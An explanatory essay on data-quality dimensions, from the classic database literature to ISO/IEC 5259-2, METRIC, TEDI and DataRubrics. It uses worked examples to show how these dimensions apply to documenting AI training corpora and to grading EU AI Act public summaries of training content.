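# Data-Quality Dimensions and the Documentation of AI Training Data

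## What data-quality dimensions are and what they can be applied to

Data quality is how well data suit the purposes people have for them. Researchers in databases and information systems divide it into *dimensions*, which are the separate aspects on which people can judge data. Completeness is the share of the required information that is present. Consistency is agreement between statements that ought to agree, whether they appear in one document, several documents, or successive versions of the same document. Timeliness is whether data are recent enough for their use. Correctness, which many authors call accuracy, is whether a record matches what it describes. A *metric* is a question or formula that assigns a number to a dimension.

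Most of this vocabulary developed around business databases in the 1980s and 1990s. Since 2026, researchers have also used it to grade descriptions of AI training data, one dimension at a time. The developer of an AI model trains it on a *corpus*, a body of text and other media that may run to trillions of words, and often publishes some description of what it contains. Outsiders can seldom inspect the corpus, so the description may be all they have. A high grade is useful because a reader learns more from a full description than from an empty one, but it is much less clear whether it helps an auditor predict how the trained model will behave. The older literature has no ready answer because customer databases, unlike models, have no behavior to predict.

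### Fitness for use and conformity to requirements

Data researchers took two ideas of quality from manufacturing. Joseph Juran, an engineer who wrote handbooks on quality control, held that a good product is fit for its use, which makes the user the judge. Philip Crosby, a quality manager who became a consultant, defined quality as conformity to requirements, which an inspector checks by comparing the product with a written specification.

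A mailing list can meet Crosby's definition of quality but not Juran's. If every postcode has the right number of digits and every mandatory field is filled in, the list conforms to its specification, but it may still be useless to a charity that wants to telephone its donors. Crosby's definition is easier to apply because an inspector needs only the specification, whereas Juran's requires someone to name a user and a purpose first.

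Current definitions of data quality tend to cover both generic requirements, which hold whatever the purpose, and specific ones, which depend on the task. *Data Quality Assessments* (Foorthuis, 2026) defines data quality as fitness for use by consumers, including uses that nobody has thought of yet. Including unforeseen uses makes room for generic requirements, such as that a date field should contain valid dates. How quickly data should arrive is a specific requirement, since a management report can arrive once a month but a security alert should arrive at once. Descriptions of AI training data fit neither category neatly, because a copyright holder and a safety auditor read the same form, with the same fixed headings, for different reasons.

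### Dimensions taken from data users

Before the mid-1990s, most researchers chose their dimensions by intuition. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, instead surveyed people who worked with data. They began with 25 data users in industry and 112 business students with work experience, who listed 179 attributes of good data. They then sent a questionnaire to 1,500 alumni of an American MBA programme, asking them to rate 118 attributes from 1 (extremely important) to 9 (not important), and received 355 usable replies. Accuracy was rated most important, with a mean of 1.77, but respondents also valued many other attributes, and 99 of the 118 averaged 5 or better. Factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, yielded twenty dimensions.

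Twenty seemed too many for practical work. Wang and Strong had eighteen people sort the dimensions, printed on cards, into piles. They adjusted their own provisional grouping in the light of the piles, dropped five dimensions, and had twelve other people repeat the exercise with the categories given. This second group put 81 percent of the cards where the researchers expected them. Fifteen dimensions remained, in four categories:

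- intrinsic quality: accuracy, objectivity, believability, reputation;
- contextual quality: value added, relevancy, timeliness, completeness, appropriate amount of data;
- representational quality: interpretability, ease of understanding, consistent representation, concise representation;
- accessibility: ease of access, and security of access.

Wang and Strong first grouped completeness with accuracy, as a quality data have in themselves, but it later changed category. Only four of the eighteen sorters agreed with the original grouping, while twelve put completeness with relevancy. People who use data seem to consider them complete when they have everything the task requires.

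Traceability, the closest of the twenty dimensions to a record of where data come from, was dropped from the framework. Sorters had disagreed about which category it belonged in, and survey respondents had not ranked it high. But when managers at an investment firm who believed their data were perfect tried the framework with their own users, one complaint was that users needed to know more about sources to judge the data's reputation and believability. Users may want a record of sources mainly as evidence of other qualities like these.

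It is unclear how widely the list applies. Wang and Strong had fewer replies per item than factor analysts recommend, although most of the dimensions reappeared when they re-ran the analysis in other ways. The four categories began as their own proposal. The respondents were business graduates, whose needs may differ from those of someone auditing a language model. Wang and Strong also concede that a list drawn from surveys cannot be proved complete from first principles.

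### Dimensions derived from failures of representation

In *Anchoring Data Quality Dimensions in Ontological Foundations* (a 1994 manuscript published in 1996), Wand and Wang found that the literature had no agreed definition even of accuracy, its most cited dimension. Authors tended to explain it only as correctness. To address this, Wand and Wang worked out what can go wrong when one thing represents another, without consulting users.

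On this account, an information system represents some part of the world. R is the set of states that part of the world can be in, and S is the set of states the data can be in. People who enter data translate a state in R into a state in S, and people who read the data try to work out the original state in R. They can do this reliably only if every state in R has at least one state in S that stands for it, and no state in S stands for two different states in R. Each way these conditions can fail gives a data-quality dimension.

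*Completeness* fails when the data cannot represent some state of the world, as in a customer database that cannot record a foreign address. *Unambiguity* fails when the data represent two states of the world in the same way, as when a single telephone field does not distinguish a home number from an office one. *Meaningfulness* fails when the data are in a state that represents nothing in the world. *Correctness* fails when someone enters data that represent the wrong state of the world. Wand and Wang call the last two failures garbling and attribute them mostly to human error in running the system, whereas incompleteness and ambiguity are faults in its design.

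Wand and Wang's list omits consistency, which may surprise readers used to the survey tradition. They do not treat two different records of the same fact as a deficiency in itself, because a reader can still recover the fact. A problem arises when parts of a system change at different times. If an investment firm updates an exchange rate in one subsystem but not another, a reader can infer two different rates, so the data are ambiguous.

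By 1996 the field had two definitions of completeness, one relative to a task and one relative to the world, in two papers with an author in common. Wand and Wang present the second as independent of use and therefore comparable across applications. This assumes that the system's requirements already capture what its users truly want, so the definition still depends on purpose through those requirements. Haug (2024), in *Intrinsic data quality dimensions*, considers their paper very influential but disputes some of its assumptions.

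### From a dimension to a number

In 2002, Leo Pipino, Yang Lee and Richard Wang set out the common forms of data-quality metric. The *simple ratio* is 1 minus the share of outcomes that are bad. The *minimum* is the lowest of several scores, used when one weak part spoils the whole. The *weighted average* multiplies each score by a weight that reflects its importance and adds the results, with weights that add up to 1.

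This section uses one invented example for all of them. A developer describes a small corpus with the sentence "The corpus holds 1,000 documents from four sources, all in English" and the following table, which gives times in months.

| Source | Documents | Language | Licence | Age when collected | Time held before release | Shelf life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News archive | 500 | English | Commercial | 1 | 5 | 12 |
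| Encyclopaedia | 100 | English | Open | 0 | 6 | 24 |
| Web forum | 300 | | | 12 | 12 | 20 |
| Statutes | 100 | French | | 6 | 6 | 60 |

Completeness is the share of required cells that are filled. Four sources with six fields each make 24 cells, of which three are empty, so completeness is 1 − 3/24 = 0.875. A reader who requires only language and licence counts eight cells and gets 1 − 3/8 = 0.625. Both scores are correct, because they use different lists of required fields. Whoever writes the list strongly influences the score, since adding fields that every developer can easily fill will raise it.

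Consistency here is the share of the sentence's statements that agree with the table. The statements about the total and the number of sources agree, but "all in English" does not, because the table includes the French statutes. Two of the three statements agree, so the score is 0.67.

Timeliness takes more work. Ballou, Wang and colleagues (1994), in *Modeling Information Manufacturing Systems to Determine Information Product Quality*, build it from the age of the data and the speed at which they go out of date. The age at the moment of delivery, which they call currency, is

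currency = delivery time − input time + age at input

and the score is

timeliness = [max(1 − currency / shelf life, 0)]^s

where shelf life is the length of time for which the data stay valid, and the exponent *s* sets how severely the score drops as the data age. With *s* = 1, the news archive has a currency of 5 + 1 = 6 months against a shelf life of 12, and scores 0.5. The encyclopaedia scores 0.75 and the statutes 0.8. The forum posts are 24 months old with a shelf life of 20. The ratio exceeds 1, and the maximum in the formula stops the score at 0.

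An analyst who sets *s* at 2 would give the news archive 0.25, and one who sets it at 0.5 would give it 0.71. Ballou and colleagues say that this choice is a matter of judgement. The shelf life is also a matter of judgement, although they describe the speed at which data go stale as an intrinsic property. That is right for their extreme case, since George Washington will remain the first American president however old the record is. But they also observe that yesterday's closing prices are good enough for a long-term investor and worthless to a trader who buys and sells by the minute, so the shelf life of the same prices must depend on who uses them. A timeliness score also goes out of date. Six months after release, the news archive has used up its whole shelf life and scores 0, even though its text is unchanged.

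The overall score also depends on how the individual scores are combined. Ballou and colleagues suggest a weighted average for merged sources, with weights that might be based on size. Weighted by number of documents, the corpus has a timeliness of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.405. Taking the minimum instead gives 0, which is the forum's score.

The same thing happens when scores are combined across dimensions. The scores for completeness, consistency and timeliness are 0.875, 0.67 and 0.405. Their minimum is 0.405, and their average with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is 0.72. A reader who cares most about recent data and reverses the weights gets 0.58. Ballou and colleagues allow for this in their formula for the value of an information product, where the weight on timeliness differs from customer to customer.

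*The Five Facets of Data Quality Assessment* (Mohammed, Ehrlinger and colleagues, 2024) separates measuring data quality from judging whether the measured quality is sufficient for a task, and treats the two as different kinds of difficulty. The figures above are only measurements. Whether 0.72 is good enough depends on how the data will be used.

### Provenance, and what needs an outside reference

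*Provenance* is the record of where data came from, who or what produced them, and how they were changed. Mohammed and colleagues use the term for information about the origins of data, their providers, and other organisations that helped create or transform them. What produced the data now matters to AI developers because many of them train on *synthetic data*, which are generated by a model. Unlike the other dimensions, provenance is itself a set of statements, each of which may be missing, out of date or false. The licence column in the table covers a small part of provenance.

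Suppose an inspector calls the news publisher and learns that it never granted a licence. One of the five entries under language and licence is now known to be false, so correctness for those two columns is at most 4/5. The completeness score stays at 0.875 because it counts filled cells, whether or not their entries are true. The inspector could not have found the error from the table alone.

Mohammed and colleagues note that most metrics for correctness require reference data to compare the records with. Representativity, the degree to which data share the characteristics of what they are meant to stand for, also needs a reference, although summary statistics often suffice. A second dataset is not automatically a reference. Foorthuis describes a comparison of cancer patients' records in two medical registries. The researchers found discrepancies but could not resolve them immediately because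 neither registry counted as the truth, so the corrections had to wait until each patient's next visit.

Consistency requires much less information to check, since an evaluator needs only the statements themselves. To check format, the evaluator also needs a set of rules. To check timeliness, the evaluator needs dates and must decide how long the data stays useful, which requires knowledge of the task.

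The knowledge needed to check completeness depends on how it is defined. Anyone with a list of required fields can count the empty ones, if they know how empty fields are marked. Mohammed and colleagues warn of hidden gaps such as "-99" or "EMPTY", which a program will treat as values unless some note explains them. Judging completeness in Wand and Wang's sense, whether the data can express everything that is the case, requires a view of the world that the data describe.

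Authors do not always use separate terms for these. *Quality of Descriptive Information on Cultural Heritage Objects* (2026) uses "accuracy" for five things, including *syntactic* accuracy (whether the record follows the grammar of its format) and *semantic* accuracy (whether it describes the domain correctly). A program can score the syntax of a museum record without anyone examining the object it describes. A high accuracy score therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind the evaluator measured. Below, "correctness" always means semantic accuracy.

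### Documentation as data about data

*Dataset documentation* is a document that describes a corpus or dataset and is separate from the data itself. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets* in 2018, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators answer a list of questions about why they made it, how they collected it and what uses they recommend. Researchers at Google proposed *data cards* in 2022 to present similar information in a shorter, structured form. A *public summary* is the description of training content that Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires from developers of general-purpose models. The European Commission has issued a template for it.

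All of these are metadata, or data about data, which librarians were scoring long before AI developers began writing it. *The Continuum of Metadata Quality* (Bruce and Hillmann, 2004) set out the framework that shaped the discussion in libraries, archives and museums. Bruce and Hillmann had in mind large pooled collections, where one catalogue combines records written by many institutions to many standards. They name seven characteristics: completeness, accuracy, provenance, conformance to expectations, logical consistency and coherence, timeliness, and accessibility. Most of these are familiar from the database literature, but applying them to the record that describes a book or a dataset is new.

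As a result, some of the terms change meaning. *Provenance* now includes the origin of the description. *EngMeta* (2020), which presents a metadata scheme for computational engineering and checks it against each of Bruce and Hillmann's criteria, calls for provenance information about the metadata as well as the data. *Timeliness* now concerns whether the description still matches the dataset, so a description can become outdated when somebody changes the dataset, even if every fact in the dataset is current. Both changes are useful for AI documentation, because a reader of a public summary has good reason to ask who wrote it and whether the developer has added data since.

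Metadata research also provides an example of grading descriptions without access to the things described. *Metadata in the BioSample Online Repository are Impaired by Numerous Anomalies* (2017) reports an audit of records in BioSample, an American public repository of descriptions of biological samples. The audit covered only fields with expectations that a computer can verify, and counted metadata as good if the fields were controlled and the values complied. This approach applies Crosby's definition and is sensible for a large repository, but it passes a record that gives the wrong tissue in the approved vocabulary.

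The library work has two limits as a precedent for grading AI developers' documents. First, readers who doubt a catalogue record can usually check it against the object it describes, while most training corpora are closed. Second, a catalogue record is meant to help people find an object and decide whether to use it, not to predict how it will affect them. Even for that limited purpose, the Digital Library Federation's *Metadata Assessment Framework and Guidance* calls metadata quality subjective and tells each institution to define it according to its own needs.

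### Corpus, document, fit and model

A dimension can apply to a corpus, to the document about the corpus, or to the fit between them, and each requires a different measurement. Completeness, applied again to the invented corpus, is the clearest example.

Completeness of the *corpus* is the share of the wanted data that the developer has. If the developer planned to include the statutes of ten countries but has those of only one, the legal part of the corpus scores 0.1. Completeness of the *document* is the share of the required statements that the developer has made, which was 0.875. Completeness of the *fit* between them is the share of the corpus that the document mentions. If the inspector gets access to the training files and finds a fifth source, 1,000 customer-service chats that the document doesn't mention, then the document covers four of the five sources, or 0.8. Counted by individual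 texts, it covers 1,000 of 2,000, or 0.5.

None of these scores can be inferred from the others. The developer could fill in the three empty cells and raise the document's score to a perfect 1 without mentioning the chats. An evaluator without access to the files can compute only the document's score, and nearly everyone who grades a frontier developer's disclosures lacks that access.

Wand and Wang's scheme describes the fit between document and corpus well, if the corpus stands in for the world and the document for the information system. The document is then incomplete when the corpus has a feature that the form's headings give no way to express. Ambiguity may be the more serious fault. A phrase such as "publicly available web data" is true of an enormous number of different corpora, so a reader cannot tell which one the developer used. A document can give a true answer under every heading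 and may still fail to distinguish two corpora that would produce quite different models.

The *model* is a fourth thing, further removed than the others. Developers train it in stages. *Pretraining*, the first and largest stage, mostly uses general text and other media. *Post-training* then shapes the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. *Fine-tuning* means further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. A document that covers one stage in detail may leave out another that affected the model's behaviour more. A *behaviour audit* investigates what a model does or is disposed to do, by testing it, examining its internals or searching its training data. Such audits must account for *side effects*, which are changes in behaviour outside the subject of the data that caused them. If the customer-service chats had the side effect of making the model more deferential when people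 asked it about their medication, a correct entry reading "customer service, English, 1,000 documents" would give little warning of it.

We can therefore infer a model's behaviour from a document only if the document matches the corpus in the respects that matter, and if someone can predict the result of training from those respects. Scores for the document alone don't establish either condition.

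Statisticians have a formal way of putting the dependence on purpose. Kenett and Shmueli (2014), in *On information quality*, define information quality, or InfoQ, as the potential of a dataset to achieve a specific goal by means of a given method of analysis. In the notation that JMP, a maker of statistical software, uses in its training material,

InfoQ(U, f, X, g) = U( f(X | g) )

where *g* is the goal, *X* the available data, *f* the method of analysis, and *U* a measure of how useful the result is. InfoQ depends on the quality of the data and of the analysis without being the same as either. In *From Quality to Information Quality in Official Statistics* (2016), Kenett and Shmueli set it against the quality criteria of statistical agencies, which concern the usefulness of the summary figures that the agencies produce, and argue that it applies to data analysis more broadly.

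Let *X* be the developer's table and *f* a careful reading of it. *U* is 1 if the reading gives the right answer and 0 if it does not. A newspaper publisher wants to know whether news articles went into the corpus and can find the answer in the first row, so *U* is 1. An auditor uses the same table and method to find out whether the model will flatter its users. Filling the three empty cells would raise the table's completeness to 1 for both of them, but it would not change *U* for the auditor unless language or licence determines whether a model flatters people.

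## Quality lists written for machine-learning datasets

The classical dimensions suit data that people look up one record at a time. A machine-learning model learns from a whole dataset, which can be unsuitable even when every record is correct. Ten thousand accurate photographs of skin disease are poor training material for a diagnostic tool if almost all the patients have pale skin. In 2024 and 2025, four groups published lists of dimensions meant for machine learning. Two are for judging data, and two are for judging the documentation of data.

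### Lists for judging the data

ISO/IEC 25012, a 2008 data-quality standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), names fifteen characteristics. ISO/IEC 5259-2, *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), keeps fourteen of them, including accuracy, completeness, consistency and traceability, and drops confidentiality. It adds nine: auditability, balance, diversity, effectiveness, identifiability, relevance, representativeness, similarity and timeliness. In 5259-2, "currentness" means that data are of the right age, which most authors call timeliness, and "timeliness" means that data become available soon enough after the event they describe.

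Natale explains in *Data and Dataset Quality for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024) that the older model dealt with individual data, whereas machine learning also needs characteristics of groups of data. Representativeness is the clearest example, because only a group of records can match or fail to match a population. According to Natale, the standard treats provenance as one of the things that can make data more credible, rather than listing it separately. Wang and Strong's data users wanted to know about sources for the same reason.

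Most of the standard's measures are simple ratios that give the share of elements meeting a requirement. Jung, Restat and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementation Guidelines for Data Quality Metrics* that practitioners hardly use them because the standards don't explain how to decide whether an element meets the requirement. For instance, the measure of syntactic accuracy counts "syntactically accurate" values, but users must work out which values qualify.

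Jung and colleagues sorted the measures by what a program would need to compute them. Auditability and balance require only the data. Relevance, similarity and timeliness also require settings, which the program can learn from clean reference data or an expert can supply. Representativeness, effectiveness and identifiability require human judgement, and diversity can be only partly automated. The characteristic that best shows why a new list is needed is therefore one that nobody can yet score automatically. Balance is easy to compute, but the six balance measures in their inventory all concern properties of images, such as brightness, resolution and bounding boxes, so they would not work on text.

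Schwabe, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine*, built their list from published research. They identified 2,362 studies, kept 62, and extracted 383 different terms for aspects of data quality. They then grouped the terms by meaning into fifteen dimensions, in five clusters:

- measurement process: device error, human-induced error, completeness, source credibility;
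- timeliness: a single dimension of the same name;
- representativeness: variety, depth of data, target class balance;
- informativeness: understandability, redundancy, informative missingness, feature importance;
- consistency: rule-based, logical, and distribution consistency.

Some of these would have been unfamiliar to a database manager in 1996. *Target class balance* concerns the relative sizes of the categories a model has to tell apart, such as healthy and ill. *Informative missingness* means that the gaps in a dataset carry information. In one critical-care dataset, the rate of missing values correlated with the patients' diagnoses, so a model could learn from the gaps.

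METRIC has no formulas, so developers must choose a measure for each dimension, apply it, and decide whether the result is good enough for the application. Schwabe and colleagues insist that the medical purpose be specific and known, and say that the framework is not for assessing a dataset "in vacuum". This is a strict form of fitness for use, and it is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, whose developer doesn't know most of its uses in advance.

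They also give cases in which a "better" dataset produces a worse model. For example, a model trained on images with little noise may perform badly in a clinic whose images contain a lot, and adding noise to the training data can help. Scoring a dimension like this as if higher were always better would be misleading.

### Lists for judging the document

Schwabe and colleagues set documentation aside as something a dataset should have before anyone assesses its content. Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025) focus entirely on documentation in *TEDI*. They wanted to compare datasets on ethical matters such as consent and pay, and found this slow because existing documents were mostly free text. TEDI (Trustworthy and Ethical Dataset Indicators) turns 143 such matters into questions, most of which begin "Does the document mention". The possible answers are "not applicable", "no", "yes", and "yes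 with evidence or justification".

The answer to the question about voluntary consent is "yes" if a document mentions that consent was voluntary, and "yes with evidence" if it also reproduces the message that participants received. Hutiri and colleagues leave an auditor to judge whether the participants were really free to refuse. They state that a "yes" does not confirm that the dataset meets the relevant ethical standard, and that a "no" means only that the information is absent.

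They tried the scheme on 114 datasets that include human voices, from studio recordings to YouTube videos. They assessed each dataset by category of question rather than on all 143 questions, and passed it on a category if its documentation satisfied any one question there. For example, a dataset could pass on consent by satisfying one of the nine questions in that category.

Even under this generous rule, ownership and licensing was the only ethical category that more than half the datasets passed, and naming a licence was enough to pass it. Most datasets passed on provenance, except the proprietary ones, and the great majority passed on utility, which covers evaluations of how well the data serve a task. Very few had a process for removing records or retiring the dataset. Datasets gathered directly from participants or through crowdsourcing were more likely to address ethical matters, while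 the documents for scraped datasets covered almost none beyond licensing. Most datasets with more than 1,000 hours of recordings were scraped, so the largest datasets tended to have the least ethical documentation.

Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) wrote *Datasheets Aren't Enough* for overworked reviewers at AI conferences. They complain that datasheets contain open questions but no criteria for a good answer. They also object to yes-or-no checklists, which cannot record that people labelled part of a dataset and a language model labelled the rest. TEDI's extra option for evidence only partly addresses this objection.

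Their alternative, DataRubrics, has ten dimensions: data sources, annotators, novelty, how the data were created, task utility, annotation guidelines, quality assurance, coverage of human languages, coverage of non-human languages such as chemical notation, and availability of code. A reader assigns labels for each dimension and must usually give a reason and point to the relevant part of the paper. The novelty labels include new data from humans, new data from a model, translated, collated and derived. The scheme does not score new data above derived data, so the result describes a dataset without grading it.

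If a paper has no information about the people who checked the data, the rubric classes them as non-experts. The paper therefore gets the same label as one that reports its checkers had no qualifications. By contrast, TEDI distinguishes missing information from unfavorable information.

Winata and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, apply the rubric to dataset papers from several conferences. To check the method, experts labelled 100 NeurIPS submissions, and a second expert reviewed each set of labels. The researchers then re-annotated 100 data points using the model's output and found that 26 percent of the human annotations were still wrong. The experts had often missed fine details, and many of the errors came from mistaking human-written annotations for model-generated ones. The model made similar mistakes.

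These results show that agreement with experts is a poor test of the model. On the re-annotated points, a labeller that made no mistakes would have agreed with the experts only about 74 percent of the time, while one that shared their confusions would have agreed more often. The model's own output also helped to produce the 26 percent figure, so that figure is not independent of the model. Winata and colleagues conclude that a model could help people catch errors, which seems right, but is a weaker claim than saying the model can do the labelling alone.

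The table sets the four lists side by side.

| List | Keeps | Adds | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259-2 | Fourteen older characteristics, including accuracy, completeness and consistency | Nine, including representativeness, balance, diversity and auditability | The data | A number for each measure, usually a ratio |
| METRIC | Completeness, timeliness, consistency, source credibility | Variety, depth of data, class balance, informative missingness, feature importance | The data, for one known medical use | No score yet; developers choose their own measures |
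| TEDI | Provenance, metadata, quality control | Consent, pay, working conditions, privacy, harmful content, annotator records | The document | One of four answers to each question |
| DataRubrics | Sources, account of how the data were created | Annotators, guidelines, novelty, language coverage, code | The document, usually a research paper | Labels with reasons and references, from an expert or a model |

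### Which additions bear on a model's behaviour

An auditor of a model's behaviour needs data-quality dimensions that affect what the model does. *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) calls the relation between data and model behaviour "notoriously complex and difficult to establish". Newer work has not simplified it, and Schwabe and colleagues leave measuring these effects to future research.

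Jung and colleagues come closest to a test. They trained a classifier on synthetic patient records, from a set of 745,380, to predict which patients had fallen, then damaged a growing share of the cells in 36 columns. When half the cells were damaged, the classifier's ROC-AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect), dropped from 0.879 to 0.776. The quality scores that reacted to the damage also dropped. But these scores covered only accuracy, completeness and consistency, so the experiment did not test any of the nine ISO additions. The researchers also trained the classifier on clean records and damaged only those used for testing, so the experiment shows that bad inputs lead to worse predictions, but not how bad training data affects what a model learns.

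For most of the additions, then, the link to model behaviour has to be argued. The link is strongest for those that describe which examples a model is trained on and how often: representativeness, variety, depth, diversity, balance, similarity and redundancy. Studies in METRIC's review found that more data improve performance, with diminishing returns, but they mostly measured predictive performance and rarely fairness. Several of these dimensions also assume a labelled task, such as classifying X-rays, where the examples in each target class can be counted. A pretraining corpus of web text has no target classes.

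Human-induced error also has a direct link because it includes wrong labels, which a model may learn in training. METRIC also lists data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of data to distort a model's output, under source credibility. Relevance, effectiveness and feature importance have a link by definition because they measure how useful data are for a task. They are little help in prediction because scoring them requires already knowing what the model will do with the data. ISO's timeliness matters only if a delay excludes events that the model needs to learn about.

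The link is indirect for annotator records, guidelines, quality assurance and novelty. Winata and colleagues argue that machine-generated data can reflect the biases of the model that produced them, and that translated or derived data can carry over biases from the original. Both claims are plausible, but an auditor who sees the label "derived" learns only that some bias may be present, not what it is. Language coverage is more informative, because a model is unlikely to write well in a language that is missing from its training data.

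Consent, pay, working conditions and the availability of code have no direct effect on how a model behaves. Two datasets with identical contents will train the same model even if only one dataset's contributors consented and were paid. The lists include these dimensions for ethical reasons or to let others repeat the work, which are both good reasons. Auditability is similar, since an audit changes a model only if somebody acts on it. Identifiability mainly affects whether a model discloses personal information.

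TEDI's questions on harmful content are a special case because the proportion of harmful text in a corpus could plainly affect a model's behaviour. One question asks only whether the document mentions that proportion, so a document that reports 40 percent and one that reports zero both earn a "yes".

### Overlapping items and missing weights

Every group had a reason to extend the list, and Schwabe and colleagues argue more generally that each field has peculiarities that only a specialised framework can capture. If they are right, the number of lists will keep growing. Jung and colleagues report that researchers have proposed more than 200 dimensions. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (2024) gives another set for the instructions used to fine-tune language models: diversity, complexity and prompt design.

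Long lists tend to count the same fault several times. When Jung and colleagues deleted half the cells in a table of hospital data, "value completeness" and "feature completeness" both fell by 0.493. Including both in an average unintentionally doubles the weight of missing values. Misspellings lowered six scores, spread over accuracy, completeness and consistency. They also raised a seventh, which is higher when more values are unique, because almost every misspelling is unique. TEDI has separate questions on training and guidelines for data workers and for human annotators, who may be the same people. It also has nine questions on consent and two on audits, so counting the "yes" answers would give consent more than four times the weight of auditing.

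Other items conflict with each other. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a dataset with the same proportion is representative but badly balanced. Schwabe and colleagues note that deliberately overrepresenting rare diseases may help, which improves the balance but makes the dataset less representative. Anyone calculating an overall score has to decide how much weight to give each.

None of the four groups offers agreed weights for its dimensions. Schwabe and colleagues leave theirs unranked, although they estimate that six are crucial: the three under representativeness, plus feature importance, distribution consistency and human-induced error. Jung and colleagues suggest that weighted averages could work because their scores share a scale, but they list aggregation as an open problem. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026), which applies ISO/IEC 5259 to vehicle data, holds that only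 a dataset's separate characteristics have metrics and that its quality as a whole is not measurable.

The objection is serious for anyone who wants to rank datasets or developers by total score, but it matters much less to a developer who uses a list as reminders, because a repeated reminder takes little time. Evaluators who publish comparisons have an incentive to keep their lists short, and the researchers who graded the EU's public summaries used six dimensions.

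## Grading the EU's public summaries of training content

Article 53(1)(d) requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training content, and these are the summaries that the researchers graded. The summary must be "sufficiently detailed", and developers write it by filling in a template from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The obligation took effect on 2 August 2025 and covers open-source developers too, but developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market.

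### What the template asks for

Recital 107, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives the reason for the rule. A summary should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to exercise and enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) expands this into five purposes:

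- Copyright holders should be able to get relevant information about what went into a model.
- People whose personal data a developer scraped or collected should find it easier to use their data-protection rights.
- Companies that build products on a model should be able to judge how diverse its training data are, and act against discrimination if necessary.
- Researchers should be able to study the risks and harms associated with the data.
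- Markets should become more competitive, for example because rivals can learn that a developer trained one model on another's output.

The template has three parts. Part 1 identifies the developer and the model, and gives the types of media in the corpus, their approximate size, the languages, and the date of the newest data. Part 2 lists the sources. Part 3 describes how the developer honors copyright holders' opt-outs from text and data mining and removes illegal content.

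Recital 107 also protects trade secrets and calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive" instead of "technically detailed". The Commission therefore asked for different amounts of detail about different sources.

| Source | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one (over 3 percent of the public data in its medium); a general description of the rest |
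| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there are any, and in which media |
| Other private datasets | Names if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
| Scraped data | Crawlers, their purposes and behaviour, dates, types of website, and the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content (less for small firms) |
| User data | Whether the developer used any, and from which of its products |
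| Synthetic data | Names of the models that generated them, or information about models not on the market |
| Anything else | A description in prose |

The Commission asks for little about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about them. It asks for more about public datasets because they are public anyway. Developers may keep the exact mix of sources and the details of curation and training confidential. They report size only for each medium as a whole, using one of three ranges. The middle range for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so two corpora in the same range can differ in size by a factor of 10,000. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the European think tank Open Future, criticises these ranges. Open Future had proposed exact figures for size and composition.

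### From sixteen dimensions to two grades

The Commission published the template without explaining how to tell a good summary from a poor one. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, proposed a method. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the project. They found 54 papers on assessing documentation and data, judged seven of them relevant, and listed every dimension that at least three of the seven used. That gave sixteen candidates, of which they kept six, in two groups:

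- transparency: clarity, completeness, consistency, correctness;
- usefulness: accessibility (whether people can find the document and navigate it) and comprehension (whether its intended readers can understand it).

The ten they dropped include traceability and "up to date-ness", the nearest equivalents to provenance and timeliness. Each is still covered by one question under clarity, where evaluators ask whether the document has clear provenance and whether the developer published it on time.

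Blankvoort and colleagues then divided the template into seven sections, added an eighth for the document as a whole, and wrote separate questions for every piece of information in each. For the box containing the developer's name and contact details, for instance, they asked whether there is a name, whether it identifies a particular organisation, whether there are contact details, and whether these lead to a specific contact point. They wrote 242 of these questions, or metrics, in total.

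An evaluator scores each metric as 1 (sufficient), 0.5 (partially sufficient) or 0 (insufficient) and multiplies the score by a weight from 1 to 25. The researchers set the weights by discussing how much each piece of information matters to someone using the summary. The format of the document's date has a weight of 1, while each of the four questions about the list of scraped domains has a weight of 25. The published weights add up to 1,510 possible points for transparency. Completeness accounts for 40 percent of them, clarity for 35, correctness for 21 and consistency for less than 4.

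The user-data section of the summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is small enough to work through by hand. The lab publishes only percentages, but the following points reproduce them.

| Dimension | Points available | Points earned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 15 + 1 = 16 | 0.5 × 15 + 1 = 8.5 | 53.1% |
| Completeness | 3 + 5 + 15 + 3 + 1 = 27 | 3 + 5 + 0.5 × 15 + 3 + 1 = 19.5 | 72.2% |
| Consistency | 3 | 3 | 100% |
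| Correctness | 3 + 5 + 3 + 1 = 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Transparency | 58 | 43 | 74.1% |

Both half marks concern OpenAI's description of the products that supplied user data. The evaluators complained that the description linked to other pages and that the information was in several places.

Blankvoort and colleagues write that they average the dimensions to get a section's score and average the sections to get the total. Averaging the four percentages above would give 81.3, but the published score is 74.1, or 43 of 58 points. The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* correctly describes the calculation, in which evaluators add up all the points and divide by the maximum. They then convert the totals for transparency and usefulness into separate letter grades. An A+ requires 95 percent, an A 90, a B+ 80, a B 75, a C+ 60, a C 50, a D+ 40 and a D 25. Anything lower is an F.

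### Fields that do not apply

Evaluators leave inapplicable questions out of both the points earned and the points available. For example, a developer that used no synthetic data does not lose points for not naming a model that generated such data. This is fair to the developer, but it makes the percentages hard to compare.

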